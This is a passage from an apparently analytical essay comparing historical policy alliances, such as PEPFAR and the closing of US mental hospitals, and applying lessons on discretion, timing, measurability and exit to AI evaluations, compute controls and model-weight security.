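The alliance began to break up in 2023, when a dispute over abortion delayed the next renewal. In March 2024 Congress agreed to only one more year, and that authorization expired on 25 March 2025. The lapse itself did limited damage because most of PEPFAR is permanent law and can continue as long as Congress funds it. Only eight temporary provisions ended, including the rule on how much to spend on treatment.

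The administration did much more damage than the lapse. It froze foreign aid in January 2025 and later dissolved the US Agency for International Development, which had run more of PEPFAR than any other agency. This disrupted services even though Congress had already provided the money (Smart, *After US aid upheaval, State Department lays out a new global health*, 2026). The AIDS charity amfAR found that more than 1,700 treatment sites had closed (PBS News, *New report reveals consequences of Trump administration's HIV/AIDS funding cuts*, 2026). In July 2026, 120 awards for HIV work by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were due to expire within three months, with no concrete replacement (Kent, *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty*, 2026).

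About as many people were on treatment in late 2025 as a year earlier, but far fewer were getting tested or starting treatment. The State Department now plans five-year agreements under which other countries gradually take over the costs. Congress still provided $6 billion for 2026, so the alliance had kept much of its support there, but it had lost control of the officials who spent the money.

### The closing of the mental hospitals

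American state mental hospitals held 558,239 patients in 1955 and fewer than 72,000 in 1994, a fall of 87%, or 92% after allowing for population growth (Lain 2024, *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions*). *Prevention Over Punishment* (Silver and Hancq 2024) counted 36,150 beds in 2023, 52% of them occupied by people the criminal justice system had sent there. Some of the decline would have been right under any policy. PsychiatryOnline notes that many patients in 1955 were old people with dementia or people with intellectual disabilities, who would never be in a state hospital today.

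Civil libertarians wanted to free mental patients who had committed no crime and often lived in filthy, violent wards, while budget-cutters wanted to stop paying for the wards. Civil liberties lawyers persuaded courts to make involuntary commitment much harder. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that Congress created in 1965, would help pay for nursing homes but not for care in mental hospitals, so states could save money by moving patients to nursing homes. Harcourt (2011), in *Reducing Mass Incarceration*, points to several other causes, including changes in psychiatry and in public attitudes, so the alliance did not empty the hospitals by itself.

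The civil libertarians' plan also depended on care outside the hospitals. In 1963 Congress agreed to help fund community mental health centres, but states and the federal government built only half the planned centres and gave those too little money. President Nixon tried to withhold funds that Congress had approved, and in 1981 President Reagan's changes cut federal support by a third. Many former patients ended up on the streets or in jail. The historian David Rothman had served on the boards of two organisations that critics blamed for the hospital closures. He nevertheless wrote in The American Prospect (1991) that the failure to deliver suitable services was "hardly debatable".

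The budget-cutters had a reason to let states close hospitals without providing the promised community care. Lain writes that community care turned out not to be cheaper than hospital care. Providing it would therefore have used up the savings from closing hospitals. As a hypothetical example, if each kind of care cost a state $100 a day per patient, closing a hospital bed would save $100 a day with no care afterwards, but nothing with proper care.

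The civil libertarians had little power to insist on services. The rights they had won in court could stop a state from confining someone but could not make it provide services, as Bagenstos (2025) explains in *The Limits of Negative Rights Claims in Social Change Litigation*. They got a better legal tool in 1999, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Olmstead v. L.C.* that states must serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate. Advocates used the ruling to win housing and treatment in many states. But in *The Past and Future of Deinstitutionalization Litigation*, Bagenstos (2012) expected their old partners to be the biggest obstacle to further progress, because better services cost money.

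Closing the hospitals still helped many people. Silver and Hancq, who want more hospital beds, accept that many people who would once have lived in these institutions now live successfully outside them. VOR, a group that defends institutions for people with severe intellectual disabilities, argues in *Will it be different this time?* (2013) that some people still need such places, and condemns forcing residents out. It also wants states to build good community homes before they move anyone.

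### Six alliances compared

The table compares the six historical alliances on four features that might help explain how they turned out.

| Alliance | Discretion left after enactment | Did both halves arrive together? | Could people measure the results? | Who could exit? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers | High: the EPA chose the percentage and the ceiling | Yes, one device served both | Yes, in tons of sulfur dioxide | Either partner, but the law would remain | New plants got scrubbers, and the partners fought over the ceiling |
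| Ethanol | High: the EPA could waive volumes | No, corn came before cleaner fuels | Gallons yes, emissions much less | Climate advocates, without ending the mandate | Farmers kept their market, and most of the cleaner fuel never came |
| Nuclear treaty | Low on the ban, high on disarmament | No, the ban came first | Uranium yes, good faith no | Any member, with three months' notice | Few new nuclear powers, but the original five kept their weapons |
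| Airlines | Low: the law closed the board | Yes, for the most part | Yes, in fares and new routes | Neither partner could undo it without a new law | Both partners got most of what they wanted |
| PEPFAR | Medium: Congress set shares, officials chose projects | Yes, in each year's budget | Yes, in people on treatment | Congress by refusing funds, a president by holding them back | Two decades of support, then deep disruption |
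| Mental hospitals | High: states chose what to fund | No, closures came first | Beds yes, quality of care much less | Budget-cutters, once the wards had closed | Hospitals emptied, and community care lacked money |

The timing of what each partner gets from the deal seems to matter most. In all three cases where one partner had to wait, it got much less than it had hoped for. Officials' discretion is less clearly decisive, since PEPFAR gave them a fair amount and still kept both partners for twenty years.

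The table can help readers decide what to check in a new bargain, but six chosen cases cannot show how likely the bargain is to fail. All six are famous and produced a law, a treaty or a large change in policy, so the table leaves out alliances that broke up before achieving anything. Anyone who picks features after learning how the cases ended can also find some that fit the outcomes.

### The same features in the AI measures

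Evaluations leave much to discretion because someone has to decide what a worrying result means. They do well on timing if everyone sees the report, since halters and racers then get the information on the same day. The secrecy of the 2026 framework removes much of that advantage. Testers can count the faults they find but not the disasters they prevent, so evaluations have no equivalent of PEPFAR's count of people on treatment. For now, companies can easily leave the voluntary framework or stop inviting outside evaluators.

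Compute controls look more like the closing of the mental hospitals. Racers already have export controls, while halters are still waiting for domestic inspections and a limit on American training runs. Those measures would take away some of the lead that export controls protect for the racers, much as paying for community care would have used up the budget-cutters' savings. Inspectors can count chips in principle, but estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by a factor of ten. The Commerce Department can also tighten or loosen its export rules without a vote in Congress, so whoever controls the department has discretion over the rules and can leave the coalition most easily.

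Weight security has the best combination of features. If a law required one of RAND's security levels by a set date, officials would have fairly little left to decide, and the halt, pacing and race camps would all benefit as soon as a laboratory complied. But its success is hard to measure, because a company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, so even a long period without known thefts is poor evidence that the protection works. If the law allowed a company to publish its weights, the company could also leave the arrangement at any time by doing so, and nobody could make those weights secret again.
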